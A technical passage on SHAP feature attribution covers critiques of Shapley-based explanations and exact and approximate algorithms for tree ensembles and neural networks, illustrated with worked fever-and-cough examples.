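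SHAP values in log-odds cannot be converted one by one into probabilities. Suppose a model computes the log-odds of default as −4, plus 2 for a low income and 2 for a missed payment, with no interaction between the two. Each applies to half the applicants, independently of the other. An applicant with both has log-odds of 0, and the average is −2, so each feature gets a SHAP value of +1.

In probabilities, the four kinds of applicant have default risks of 1.8%, 11.9%, 11.9% and 50%. The base value is the average, 18.9%. For the applicant with both features, each feature gets 15.5 percentage points. Seven of those 31 points now come from an interaction, which exists only because the logistic function is curved. The curve also means that the average log-odds, −2, converts to 11.9%, not 18.9%.

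The scale can also change which feature ranks first. A feature that raises a risk from 0.01% to 0.1% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while one that raises it from 30% to 60% adds only 1.25. In percentage points, the first effect is 0.09 and the second is 30. Log-odds suit an analyst who cares about relative changes in small risks, but probabilities are better for working out how many more defaults the model predicts.

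### Does fair division explain a model?

Kumar and colleagues question whether axioms for dividing profits are suitable for explaining predictions. They mainly question additivity, which a game theory textbook they cite calls "mathematically convenient". Without additivity, other rules become possible, such as giving zero to features that never add anything and splitting the total equally among the rest. That rule would be useless for a linear model because it would give large and tiny effects the same score. Kumar and colleagues argue that the Shapley value is just as uninformative for some models that don't simply add up separate feature effects.

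One example is a model that multiplies d independent features, each with an average of zero. As long as any feature is unknown, the average prediction is zero, so every feature gets f(x)/d. If the values are 1, 2 and 50, the prediction is 100 and each feature gets 33.3. This equal split is a defensible way to explain why the prediction differs from the average, because replacing any one of the three values with its mean would bring the prediction to zero. But it doesn't help someone who wants to know which feature to change. Adding 1 to the first feature would double the prediction, while adding 1 to the third would raise it by only 2%.

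The same problem can arise even with a single feature. In another of their examples, the model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)² and x has a bell-shaped distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The average prediction is 0. A person with x = 1 gets the highest possible score, 2, so the SHAP value of x is +2. Any change in x would lower this person's score, but they might conclude from the positive SHAP value that a larger x would raise it.

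Kumar and colleagues also doubt that an average over all orders resembles the explanations people give each other. They describe a beetle whose wings grow long at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. People tend to name the temperature as the cause, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. For a beetle with both mutations, compared with one that has neither and lives at a different temperature, the Shapley formula gives the most credit to temperature (⅔) but still gives ⅙ to each mutation.

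Kumar and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Kaur and colleagues in which many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP output represents but still used it to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. Kumar and colleagues still accept Shapley values in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

### The same SHAP value for opposite behaviour

The quadratic example is one case of a general result by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. They consider a user who sees a feature's score for one row and wants to know how the model would respond to a small change in that feature. Their theorem covers every method that is both complete (another term for locally accurate) and linear, including SHAP. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own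 function.

The proof keeps the model's predictions fixed near the row being explained and changes them elsewhere. For example, two lending models might use only income and make the same predictions for all incomes between $45,000 and $55,000. At $50,000, both predict a 60% chance of approval, and that chance rises with income. If the average prediction over the background data is 40% for the first model and 80% for the second, income's SHAP value is +20 percentage points in the first and −20 in the second. The same method can produce a model whose predictions fall as income rises near $50,000 but in which income's SHAP value is also +20.

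Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that, without knowing more about the model, no test based on the score alone is guaranteed to beat random guessing. Their theorem requires background data outside the neighbourhood of the row and a class of models flexible enough for the proof's construction. Neural networks easily meet the second condition. The proof uses connected straight lines, but its construction also works with the steps that boosted trees produce.

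The researchers also examined averages, because a guarantee for every possible model is a demanding standard. For models of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution, the sign of the SHAP value at x = 1 disagreed with the model's local direction in 25% to 50% of cases, across a range of backgrounds. They then trained ten neural networks on each of five tabular datasets, including credit approvals and shellfish ages, and each of three image datasets. For 20 test rows per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. In almost all of these experiments, SHAP was close to random guessing at predicting the direction of the change and detecting whether the model was sensitive to the feature. Simpler methods based on the model's local slope sometimes did much better on the tabular data.

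These results matter most for people who treat a SHAP value as advice or as a test of whether a feature has any effect. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on patient survival. The theorem does not show that SHAP incorrectly divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction, and it does not cover comparisons across many rows. In a model without interactions, for example, the slope of a feature's dependence plot equals the slope of the model's response to that feature.

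As a remedy, Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the question precisely and querying the model directly. For example, suppose the question is whether moving any of ten features by 5% can change the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the inputs, about 20,000 predictions are enough to detect over 90% of such cases without false alarms. The number of predictions needed grows exponentially with the number of features considered jointly. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorems offer no clear way forward, and proposes scores for groups of features instead. A blog post, *explainable ai works but only when we dont need it* (2023), is more pessimistic, arguing that the methods come with useful guarantees mainly for models simple enough not to need explaining.

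### Relevant features with a SHAP value of zero

The patient with a fever but no cough illustrates a different objection. Model A gives this patient a score of 0 and would do so even without the fever, because it gives 0 to everyone without a cough. Yet Fever's SHAP value is positive (+10) because learning of the fever before the cough status raises the expected score from 20 to 40.

Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva consider such scores misleading. In their analysis, a set of features is sufficient for a prediction if keeping the values of those features keeps the prediction the same, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. For the patient with a fever but no cough, the absence of a cough is sufficient, so Cough is relevant and Fever is not. *The Inadequacy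 of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that irrelevant features can get non-zero SHAP values and outrank relevant ones, and that relevant features can get zero. In an example from their *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023), the only irrelevant feature of a four-feature decision tree has the largest absolute SHAP value.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) uses a small tree with two yes-or-no features. If the first is 1, the output is 1. If the first is 0, the output is −½ when the second is 0 and 1½ when the second is 1. All four combinations are equally common. For the row where both features are 1, the coalition values are ¾ with neither feature known, 1 with only the first known, 1¼ with only the second known, and 1 with both known. Adding the first feature changes the value by ¼ if it is added before the second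 and by −¼ if it is added after. Its SHAP value is therefore 0, even though its value alone guarantees the output here. The second feature's SHAP value is ¼.

This fault also occurs with features that aren't yes-or-no. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that such cases exist for whole families of classifiers, and Létoffé and colleagues describe continuous models with the same fault.

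Whether these scores are wrong depends on what importance means. Sufficiency concerns which features would keep the output at 1, whereas SHAP divides the difference between that output and the average, ¾, among the features. In the small tree, knowing the first feature raises the expected output in one order and lowers it in the other, and its score of zero is the correct average of the two changes. The first feature still appears in the global ranking, with a mean absolute SHAP value of ¼ over the four rows, compared with ½ for the second. But many people read a zero as "this feature played no part in the decision", and a refused applicant who read it that way would be mistaken.

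One objection to the critics' definition is that relevance depends on which sufficient sets count as explanations. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers this by proving that a feature irrelevant under their definition remains irrelevant if only the smallest sufficient sets count. It also reports that, in early experiments, using fixed reference rows gave even worse results than averaging over the data.

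Their later work keeps Shapley's formula and replaces the value function. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the misleading scores entirely to using average predictions as coalition values, and *The Explanation Game* (2025) also proposes a new definition. Létoffé and colleagues describe a corrected version in which a coalition is worth 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. A feature then gets zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the small tree, the first feature gets 1 and the second gets 0. For numeric predictions, the analyst must also choose how much the output can change and still count as the same.

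The correction discards information that SHAP values contain. Corrected scores have no sign and do not add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. For the patient with both symptoms in Model B, each symptom gets a corrected score of ½ because only the two together guarantee a prediction of 90, unless the analyst allows changes of 80 points or more. The extra 10 points for a cough give Cough the higher SHAP value but do not affect the corrected scores.

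Létoffé and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on ten tabular datasets and one set of handwritten digits. Their overlap measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top few features. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree on a simple flower dataset, 0.05 to 0.43 for boosted trees on three datasets, and 0 for a neural network on the digits. They conclude that the rankings are essentially unrelated, which is too strong for the simplest models but fits the complex ones. For complex models, their software checks sufficiency only against a sample of rows, so a set of features that passes may still fail on other rows.

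## Computing SHAP values for gradient-boosted trees

A model with 100 features has about 10³⁰ coalitions, too many to evaluate one at a time. Boosted trees still allow an exact calculation because the calculation splits into small pieces. The SHAP values of an ensemble are the sums of the SHAP values of its trees, and each tree's output is a sum over its leaves. A leaf adds its number to the prediction if the row passes every test on the path from the top of the tree to that leaf, and adds zero otherwise, so only the features tested on that path can affect what the leaf adds. XGBoost's trees are at most six levels deep by default, so each path involves at most six features and 2⁶ = 64 coalitions, however many columns the table has.

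The shortcut works for marginal SHAP because filling in a feature that a tree never tests cannot change the tree's output. It fails for conditional SHAP. Even if a tree tests only blood pressure, knowing a patient's age changes its expected output, because older patients tend to have higher blood pressure. Conditional values are therefore much harder to compute, as Filom and colleagues note.

### Path-dependent TreeSHAP

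Lundberg and colleagues published the first fast algorithm in 2018. It needs no background data because a trained tree records how many training rows reached each node. To find the value of a coalition, the algorithm starts at the top of the tree and follows the branch the row takes whenever a node tests a known feature. If the feature is unknown, it follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training rows. The coalition's value is the weighted average of the values at the leaves the algorithm reaches.

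For example, Model A tests Fever first and gives a score of 80 only to patients with both fever and cough. Suppose we know only that the patient has a cough. Half the training rows went down each branch of the Fever test, so the value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 80 = 40.

The same calculation is easy to write as a formula for a single leaf. Let c be the leaf's number, and let w_j be the share of training rows that pass the path's test on feature j, among those that reach the test. (If the path tests j more than once, w_j is the product of these shares.) When nothing is known, the leaf contributes r, which is c multiplied by all the shares. Learning feature j multiplies this contribution by q_j, which is 1/w_j if the row passes the tests on j and 0 if it fails one. The contribution to the value of a coalition S is therefore

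v(S) = r × Π_{j∈S} q_j

where q_j is 1 for a feature that the path does not test. In Model A, the only leaf that matters has c = 80 and two shares of ½, so r = 20. For the patient with both symptoms, each q_j is 2. The four coalitions are worth 20, 40, 40 and 80.

Evaluating every coalition this way takes time proportional to T × L × 2^M, where T is the number of trees, L is the largest number of leaves in any tree and M is the number of features. The fast algorithm goes through each tree once and handles all the coalitions together. At each test, it updates the proportion of coalitions that continue down each branch, keeping a separate tally for each coalition size because the Shapley formula weights coalitions by size. If a path tests the same feature twice, the algorithm undoes the first update before making the second, so the feature counts only once.

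A path needs at most about D tallies, where D is the greatest depth of any tree. At each leaf, the algorithm uses these tallies to compute a weight for each of up to D features, so the total number of steps is proportional to T × L × D². For 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features, the number of steps falls from about 10³⁶ to about 10⁸. Lundberg and colleagues explained a prediction from an XGBoost model of this size in 0.08 seconds.

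### Interventional TreeSHAP

Interventional TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and a larger group published in 2020, computes marginal SHAP. It fills in unknown features from real background rows instead of using branch shares. For each background row and each leaf, a feature on the path falls into one of four cases:

- If both the explained row and the background row pass the tests on the feature, it makes no difference to whether the leaf is reached.
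- If only the explained row passes, the feature must be known for the leaf to count.
- If only the background row passes, the feature must be unknown.
- If neither row passes, no coalition reaches the leaf, and it contributes nothing.

Suppose that a features must be known and b must be unknown. Nadel and Wettenstein (2025), in *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic*, give the resulting Shapley values in closed form. With C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n, they are

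- c / (a × C(a+b, a)) for each feature that must be known
- −c / (b × C(a+b, b)) for each feature that must be unknown

Suppose a patient in Model A has a fever but no cough, and a background patient has a cough but no fever. Model A reaches its 80-point leaf only if Fever is known and Cough is unknown, so a = b = 1. Fever gets 80/2 = 40 points and Cough gets −40. The final SHAP values average these results over the background rows.

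The number of steps per explained row is roughly proportional to T × L × m, where m is the number of background rows. Too few background rows make the result noisy. For the patient with both symptoms, Fever gets 0, 40 or 80 points depending on the background patient. When all four kinds of patient are equally common, these values average 30 with a standard deviation of 33. A random background of 100 rows therefore gives a standard error of about 3.3 points, and 1,000 rows reduce it to about 1.

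People had used interventional TreeSHAP for several years before *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (Laberge and Pequignot, 2022) gave the first complete proof of how and why it works. The paper was written partly to keep practitioners from treating TreeSHAP as a black box while using it to explain another one.

### Which variant the software uses

The current documentation for shap, the Python library that Lundberg started, lists "auto" as the default setting for tree models. This setting selects the interventional variant if the analyst supplies a background dataset and the path-dependent variant otherwise. Two analysts with the same model and the same row can therefore get different SHAP values if only one of them supplies background data. Before version 0.47, the default was "interventional".

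XGBoost and LightGBM both use the path-dependent variant in their own SHAP functions (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, 2025). The shap library runs XGBoost's code to compute path-dependent values for XGBoost models (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, 2026).

The interventional variant can divide a predicted probability or a row's log loss among the features, whereas shap's path-dependent values for an XGBoost classifier are always in log-odds. The shap documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random background rows, but Nadel and Wettenstein report that the library used at most 100 of the rows it received, without notifying the user. Liu and colleagues note the same limit. An analyst who supplies 1,000 rows should check how many the installed version uses.

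### Same predictions, different rankings

Path-dependent TreeSHAP gives the same values as marginal SHAP computed on the training data when features are independent. When features are correlated, its values can depend on the order in which a tree tests them, even if that order doesn't change any prediction.

Suppose fever and cough usually occur together: 40% of patients have both, 40% have neither, 10% have only a fever, and 10% have only a cough. Model A still scores patients with both symptoms 80 and everyone else 0, so its average score is 32. A tree can compute these scores by testing Fever first or Cough first.

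In the tree that tests Fever first, a patient known only to have a fever goes down the fever branch, where 80% of the training rows have a cough. The coalition is worth 0.8 × 80 = 64. A patient known only to have a cough goes down both branches of the Fever test. Half the training rows have a fever, so this coalition is worth only 40. The tree takes the correlation into account in the first case and ignores it in the second. Fever's SHAP value is the average of 64 − 32 and 80 − 40, which is 36. Reversing the order of the tests reverses the result:

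| SHAP values for a patient with both symptoms | Fever | Cough |
|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent, tree tests Fever first | 36 | 12 |
| Path-dependent, tree tests Cough first | 12 | 36 |
| Marginal, either tree | 24 | 24 |

Conditional SHAP also gives 24 points to each symptom, so the path-dependent values match neither definition. The two symptoms are interchangeable in these data, so the order in which a trained tree tests them would be arbitrary.

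Filom and colleagues prove the general point with a similar pair of trees. Both trees compute the same function of two features, X₁ and X₂, which outputs 2.03 if X₂ is negative. If X₂ is positive, it outputs 1 when X₁ is negative and 2 when X₁ is positive. The first tree starts by testing X₂, and the second starts by testing X₁. They chose the data so that 27% of rows get an output of 1. For these rows, the path-dependent values of X₁ and X₂ are −0.49 and −0.25 in the first tree but −0.29 and −0.45 in the second. The marginal values are −0.40 and −0.35 in both.

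In Filom and colleagues' example, the variance that remains after the first split is about 0.160 in one tree and 0.158 in the other, so a slightly different sample could change which tree training produces. They chose these numbers to answer a possible defence of path-dependent TreeSHAP, which is that training produces the better tree and the other is therefore irrelevant.

Liu and colleagues prove that path-dependent values can differ from the marginal ones even with unlimited data, and they found substantial differences in simulations. Some of the errors may cancel in an ensemble of hundreds of trees that test features in different orders, but this is not guaranteed. An analyst who wants values that depend only on the model's predictions should supply background data.

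### An integral evaluated at eight points

Quadrature-TreeSHAP, which Wettenstein and colleagues published in May 2026, computes path-dependent values faster by replacing the sum over coalitions with an integral. To see why this works, give every feature a random arrival time between 0 and 1. All orders of arrival are then equally likely, as the Shapley formula requires. If feature i arrives at time p, each other feature has already arrived with probability p. On average, feature j therefore multiplies the leaf's contribution by 1 − p + p q_j. Averaging over all arrival times of feature i gives its share of the leaf:

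φ_i = r (q_i − 1) ∫₀¹ Π_{j≠i} (1 − p + p q_j) dp

The product covers the other features on the path. For the patient with both symptoms in the original Model A, r = 20 and both values of q are 2. The integral of 1 + p from 0 to 1 is 1.5, so Fever gets 20 × 1 × 1.5 = 30 points, as before.

The expression inside the integral is a polynomial in p whose degree is at most one less than the number of distinct features on the path. Gauss–Legendre quadrature integrates a polynomial by evaluating it at a few fixed points and adding the results with fixed weights. With n points, it is exact for polynomials up to degree 2n − 1, so eight points give an exact result, apart from rounding, for paths with up to 16 distinct features. For paths with more features the result is approximate, but in tests on very deep trees, Wettenstein and colleagues found no practical benefit from using more than eight points.

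Fixing the number of points removes most of the extra computation that deep trees require. It also lets modern processors do the same arithmetic at several points at once. Wettenstein and colleagues timed the method on 12 XGBoost models, trained on four datasets, by explaining each model's predictions for 1,000 rows. On a CPU it ran 1.06 to 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP, with a median of 3.84. The smallest gain was for a small model of house prices that took about three milliseconds with either method. The largest was for a model of clothing images with trees up to 52 levels deep, where the time fell from 8.3 to 0.8 seconds. The method computed SHAP interaction values 3.8 to 58 times as fast on a CPU. On a graphics processor (GPU), it computed them more slowly than the existing method in three of 11 tests.

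Quadrature-TreeSHAP is also more accurate for very deep trees. TreeSHAP adds and subtracts large numbers that nearly cancel, so small rounding errors can become large relative to the result. In the image model, TreeSHAP's values no longer added up correctly once trees were more than 32 levels deep. Quadrature-TreeSHAP, which adds products of positive factors, stayed accurate.

XGBoost has included the method since version 3.3.0, according to its release notes, *3.3.0 (Jun 17, 2026)*. Version 3.4.0 followed in August with further work on the GPU code, listed in XGBoost's *3.4.1 Patch Release (Aug 14, 2026)*. Users can keep their existing function calls, and those who use shap with XGBoost models benefit too. However, the upgrade changes only the speed and rounding of path-dependent values, so the two trees for Model A would still rank the symptoms differently.

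*QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) presents a related method that also works with background data. It applies the same kind of integral to any model whose coalition values are sums of products, including trees and some survival models. The analyst sets a maximum error, and the method calculates in advance how many points the integral needs. On a survival problem with 396,065 features, allowing an error of one millionth cut the time per explanation from about five minutes to 0.36 seconds.

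### Large background datasets

The original interventional algorithm compares every explained row with every background row, so its running time is proportional to n × m for n explained rows and m background rows. Zern and colleagues reduced this to n + m in 2023 with PLTreeShap, and Nadel and Wettenstein's WOODELF is a faster algorithm of the same kind.

A background row affects a leaf's SHAP contribution only through which tests on the leaf's path it passes. A path with six tests allows 64 pass/fail patterns, so WOODELF can reduce millions of background rows to at most 64 counts per leaf. It computes the SHAP contribution for each pairing of a pattern for the explained row with a background pattern, then averages over the background patterns, weighted by their counts. The results form a small table for each leaf. To explain a row, WOODELF finds the row's pattern at every leaf, looks up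 the contributions and adds them. The same procedure gives path-dependent values if it uses the tree's branch shares instead of counts.

Nadel and Wettenstein tested WOODELF on an XGBoost model of 100 trees, using network traffic records with about 3 million rows to explain and 4.9 million background rows. WOODELF took 162 seconds on a CPU and 16 seconds on a GPU. PLTreeShap took 44 minutes, and they estimated that the shap library would need eight years. A single explanation rarely needs such a large background. In the Fever example, the standard error is already about 0.3 points with 10,000 rows. WOODELF's main advantage is that the analyst can use all the data instead of choosing a sample.

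WOODELF handles deep trees poorly because its preparatory work grows as 3^D, where D is the tree depth. *WOODELF-HD* (Wettenstein, Nadel and Boker, 2026) reduces this to roughly 2^D by exploiting regularities in the tables. On a fraud dataset with 118,108 rows to explain and 472,432 background rows, the new version cut the time for trees of depth 12 from 58 minutes to 104 seconds. At depth 21, it took three hours on a CPU, while the older version ran out of memory. This improvement matters for LightGBM, which sets no limit on depth by default and often grows a few very long paths.

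Filom and colleagues derive a formula for marginal SHAP values in CatBoost, whose default trees apply the same test at every node of a level. Because of this symmetry, the formula can use the share of training rows in each leaf instead of a separate background dataset. Their algorithm stores the SHAP values of every leaf in advance, so explaining a new row takes only one lookup per tree.

FastPD, by Liu and colleagues, computes the average prediction for every coalition as well as the SHAP values. An analyst can use these averages to separate a feature's own effect from its interactions of any order. The computation it needs also grows with n + m, but it grows exponentially with tree depth and with the number of features each tree uses.

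The Python library shapiq uses Quadrature-TreeSHAP for path-dependent SHAP values, and its documentation lists WOODELF as an option for large datasets.

### Gain and split counts

Gain (the improvement in fit from a feature's splits) and split counts require almost no extra computation, but both can fall for a feature when the model depends more on it.

The Fever and Cough models, again with independent symptoms, show how this happens. The gains below are reductions in squared error per patient. The split counts are for trees that split both branches, as in Lundberg and colleagues' example. In that example, outputs that round to zero still differ slightly, which justifies the extra split.

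| Score | Model A: Fever | Model A: Cough | Model B: Fever | Model B: Cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Split count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |

Model B adds 10 points for a cough, yet Cough's gain falls from 800 to 625 and its split count from 2 to 1. In Model A, the first split is on Fever and gets credit only for Fever's average effect (400). The splits on Cough below it get credit for Cough's average effect (400) and the whole interaction (400). The extra 10 points in Model B make Cough the better first split, so it moves to the top of the tree and Fever gets the credit for the interaction instead. A feature's gain can therefore fall when a larger effect moves it to the top of the tree.

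The shap library's "approximate" option has a similar fault. It uses Saabas's older method, which gives too much weight to lower splits, according to the SHAP documentation.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP avoids this fault when features are independent, but not always when they are correlated. For a patient with both symptoms, in the example where the symptoms usually occur together, it gives Cough 36 points in the version of Model A that tests Cough first. If a tree computed Model B's scores by testing Fever first, Cough would get only 15.5 points, even though it has a larger effect in Model B. Marginal SHAP gives Cough 24 points in Model A and 29 in Model B, whichever feature the trees test first.

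## Estimating SHAP values for neural networks

Exact SHAP values are feasible for boosted trees because each leaf depends on only a few features. Most neural networks lack this structure because each unit in the first layer usually combines all the features. The obvious exact method is then to evaluate every coalition of features, and each extra feature doubles the number of coalitions. With 100 background rows, explaining one row takes about 105 million predictions for 20 features and about 107 billion for 30.

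A better algorithm is unlikely to remove this obstacle for all networks. *Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that computing SHAP values for general neural networks is #P-hard. #P is a class of counting problems, such as counting how many combinations of true and false inputs make a logical formula true. A problem is #P-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in the class, and most computer scientists doubt that such algorithms exist.

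A network can represent a logical formula by outputting 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false. If all combinations of inputs are equally common in the background, the base value is the share of combinations that make the formula true. The base value also equals the prediction minus the sum of the SHAP values, so a fast method for computing SHAP values would also be a fast way to count those combinations. This hardness applies to the worst case, and SHAP values for a linear network are easy to compute whatever its size.

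### Kernel SHAP

Lundberg and Lee introduced Kernel SHAP, which estimates SHAP values from a sample of coalitions. It needs only predictions, so it works for any model. To explain one row:

1. Draw a sample of coalitions.
2. For each coalition, keep the row's values for the known features, fill in the others from the background rows, and average the network's predictions.
3. Build a table with one line per coalition and one column per feature, containing 1 if the feature is known and 0 if it is not. The average prediction is the target.
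4. Fit a weighted linear regression to this table. Its coefficients are the estimated SHAP values.

With M features, the weight of a coalition S is

w(S) = (M − 1) / [ C(M, |S|) × |S| × (M − |S|) ]

where C(M, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With four features, a coalition of one gets 3/(4 × 1 × 3) = 0.25, a coalition of two gets 3/(6 × 2 × 2) = 0.125, and a coalition of three gets 0.25 again. The very small and very large coalitions get the most weight because they isolate single features. A coalition of one gives the effect of a feature on its own, and a coalition that lacks one feature gives the effect of adding it last.

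The Kernel SHAP weighting formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions. Software handles this by requiring the regression's constant to equal the base value and its coefficients to add up to the difference between the prediction and the base value. The estimates therefore always have the right sum, even when the individual values are wrong.

If the sample includes every coalition, the regression gives the exact SHAP values. For the patient with both symptoms in Model B, the coefficients must add up to 65. Fever alone raises the average prediction by 20 points and Cough alone raises it by 25, which leaves 20 of the 65 points. The two single-feature coalitions have equal weight, so the best fit splits the remainder equally and gives Fever 30 and Cough 35, the same values as the Shapley formula.

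Lundberg and Lee tested the sampled version on two decision trees, one that used all 10 of its features and one that used 3 of 100. They repeated each estimate 200 times. Kernel SHAP needed fewer model evaluations than an older method that sampled separately for each feature, particularly when the regression included a penalty on large coefficients.

Ian Covert and Su-In Lee improved the sampling in 2021 by evaluating every coalition together with its complement, the set of all the other features. Pairs help because SHAP values depend only on the difference in value between a coalition and its complement, as Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026), in *ShapleyOG*, explain. With two features, the formula becomes

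φ_Fever = ½ [v(both) − v(neither)] + ½ [v(Fever) − v(Cough)]

For the same patient in Model B, this is ½ × 65 + ½ × (45 − 50) = 30.

### Permutation sampling

Another estimator draws a random order of the features, starts with none of them known, and makes them known one at a time. The change in the average prediction at each step is the contribution of the feature just added. Averaging each feature's contributions over many random orders estimates its SHAP value. With 20 features and 100 background rows, one order takes 2,100 predictions and yields a contribution for every feature.

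For the patient with both symptoms in Model A, Fever contributes 20 or 40 points depending on the order. The standard deviation is 10 points, so 100 random orders give a standard error of 1 point. A single order paired with its reverse would give exactly 30 points. Such a pair gives exact SHAP values for any model without interactions among three or more features, because each pairwise interaction counts toward one feature in the forward order and the other in reverse.

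The estimator of this kind in the shap library is called the "permutation explainer". It estimates SHAP values by permuting the order in which features become known. Despite its name, it is unrelated to permutation importance, which permutes the values in a column.

Permutation sampling assigns exactly zero to a feature that the network ignores, because revealing its value never changes the prediction. Kernel SHAP can assign such a feature a small positive or negative value when it uses only a sample of coalitions. These errors do not cancel in mean absolute SHAP. If a feature's true SHAP values are all zero and the errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, its mean absolute SHAP will be about 0.8 points.

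### Deep SHAP

Deep SHAP uses the network's internal structure instead of sampling coalitions. Lundberg and Lee built it on DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activity on the explained row with that on a reference row. The algorithm runs both rows through the network and records every unit's input and output. For each unit it computes a multiplier, which is the change in the unit's output divided by the change in its input. Working backwards from the prediction, it multiplies the multipliers and weights along each path, then adds the products for all paths that lead to the same feature. The feature's estimated SHAP value is this sum times the difference between the feature's values in the two rows. One forward and one backward pass cover all the features, however many there are.

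The original version uses the average row as its reference, which approximates SHAP values assuming that the features are independent and the network is linear. *BONES* (Napolitano and Cagliero, 2024), a benchmark of SHAP estimators, describes the shap library's DeepExplainer as comparing the explained row with background rows instead. Averaging over real background rows removes some but not all of the error.

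A network with a single hidden unit shows why. Let its output be

80 × max(0, 2 × Fever + Cough − 2)

This network makes the same predictions as Model A. The expression inside the brackets is 1 for a patient with both symptoms and zero or less for everyone else. Between a background patient with neither symptom and a patient with both, the unit's input rises from −2 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so the multiplier is ⅓. Fever has a weight of 2, so it gets 80 × ⅓ × 2 = 53.3 points and Cough gets 26.7, whereas the exact SHAP values are 40 each.

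| Background patient | Exact: Fever | Exact: Cough | Deep SHAP: Fever | Deep SHAP: Cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither symptom | 40 | 40 | 53.3 | 26.7 |
| Fever only | 0 | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Cough only | 80 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Both symptoms | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 30 | 30 | 33.3 | 26.7 |

The network 80 × max(0, Fever + Cough − 1) makes the same predictions, but Deep SHAP would give each symptom the correct 30 points for it. Deep SHAP's values can therefore depend on the weights that training produces, much as path-dependent TreeSHAP's values depend on the order of a tree's tests.

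Deep SHAP is exact for linear networks and for networks in which each nonlinear unit responds to only one feature. It is also exact when the two rows differ in a single feature, as in the table's second and third rows. Errors arise when several features jointly push a unit past the bend in its activation function. The estimates still add up to the right total, so checking the sum will not reveal these errors.

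### Gradients

The shap library's GradientExplainer combines SHAP with integrated gradients, a method based on the slope of the prediction with respect to each feature. It draws a background row z and a random point on the straight line from z to the explained row x. It computes the slopes at that point, multiplies each by the difference between the feature's values in the two rows, and averages over many draws:

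φ_j ≈ average of (x_j − z_j) × ∂f/∂x_j, evaluated at z + α(x − z)

Here α is uniform between 0 and 1. Moving along a straight line changes all the features at once, whereas the Shapley formula changes them one at a time. The two methods give the same values if the network has no interactions or if its interactions are simple products, such as age times blood pressure. They disagree for the single-unit network above. Its slope is twice as steep for Fever as for Cough wherever the unit is active, so with enough draws the gradient estimator also gives 33.3 and 26.7.

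Yes-or-no features cause another problem, because the estimator uses slopes at in-between values, such as halfway between no fever and fever, where the network has no training data and could behave in almost any way. The random draws also add noise, so the estimates sum only approximately to the correct total. The method does not work for boosted trees, because their predictions change in steps and the slope is zero almost everywhere.

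Napolitano and Cagliero compared the error and running time of these estimators on a table with six features. Deep SHAP, the gradient method and other estimators designed for neural networks achieved better trade-offs than Kernel SHAP and random sampling. But six features form only 64 coalitions, so an analyst could compute the exact values without an estimator.

### Bounds on the exact values

To measure an estimator's error on a larger problem, researchers need the true SHAP values. Boetius and colleagues compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on these values with the VeriSHAP algorithm. It starts with all coalitions in one group. It then passes intervals through the network layer by layer to find the lowest and highest average prediction that any coalition in the group could produce. In the single-unit network, for example, if Fever and Cough can each range from 0 to 1, the unit's input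 lies between −2 and 1, and the prediction lies between 0 and 80.

The limits on the predictions give limits on the SHAP values. VeriSHAP then splits the group into coalitions that include a certain feature and those that do not, computes tighter limits for each half, and repeats. It can stop working on a group once the upper and lower limits meet, and it does not need to split the group for a linear network.

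The researchers trained networks on public datasets and explained ten test rows from each, using 100 background rows. The table gives median times for some of the datasets. A dash means the run took more than 600 seconds or ran out of GPU memory.

| Dataset | Features | Hidden layers | Within 10% | Within 1% | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 20 | one of 8 units | 16 s | 19 s | 20 s |
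| Mushroom | 22 | one of 8 units | 17 s | 20 s | 25 s |
| Credit card default | 23 | three of 64 units | 127 s | 132 s | 133 s |
| Automobile | 25 | two of 32 units | 81 s | 213 s | 316 s |
| Breast cancer | 30 | two of 32 units | 49 s | 322 s | – |
| Annealing | 38 | two of 32 units | 269 s | – | – |
| Sonar | 60 | two of 32 units | 13 s | – | – |

The shap library's exhaustive method took 9 seconds on the German credit data, faster than VeriSHAP, but ran out of memory on every larger problem. VeriSHAP failed to produce tight bounds on three datasets with 28, 56 and 58 features. Its running time depends more on the complexity of the network's function than on the number of weights. On the mushroom data, the time grew only in proportion to the number of weights, in networks with up to 32,768 hidden units. Replacing the piecewise-linear units of the small mushroom network with smooth tanh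 units raised the time to compute exact values from 25 to 670 seconds.

The percentages in the table are margins relative to the network's output, not to the SHAP value. If the output is 80, a 10% margin is 8 points either way, which may leave the sign of a small SHAP value and the order of many features unknown. The result for 60 features is therefore much weaker than an exact explanation.

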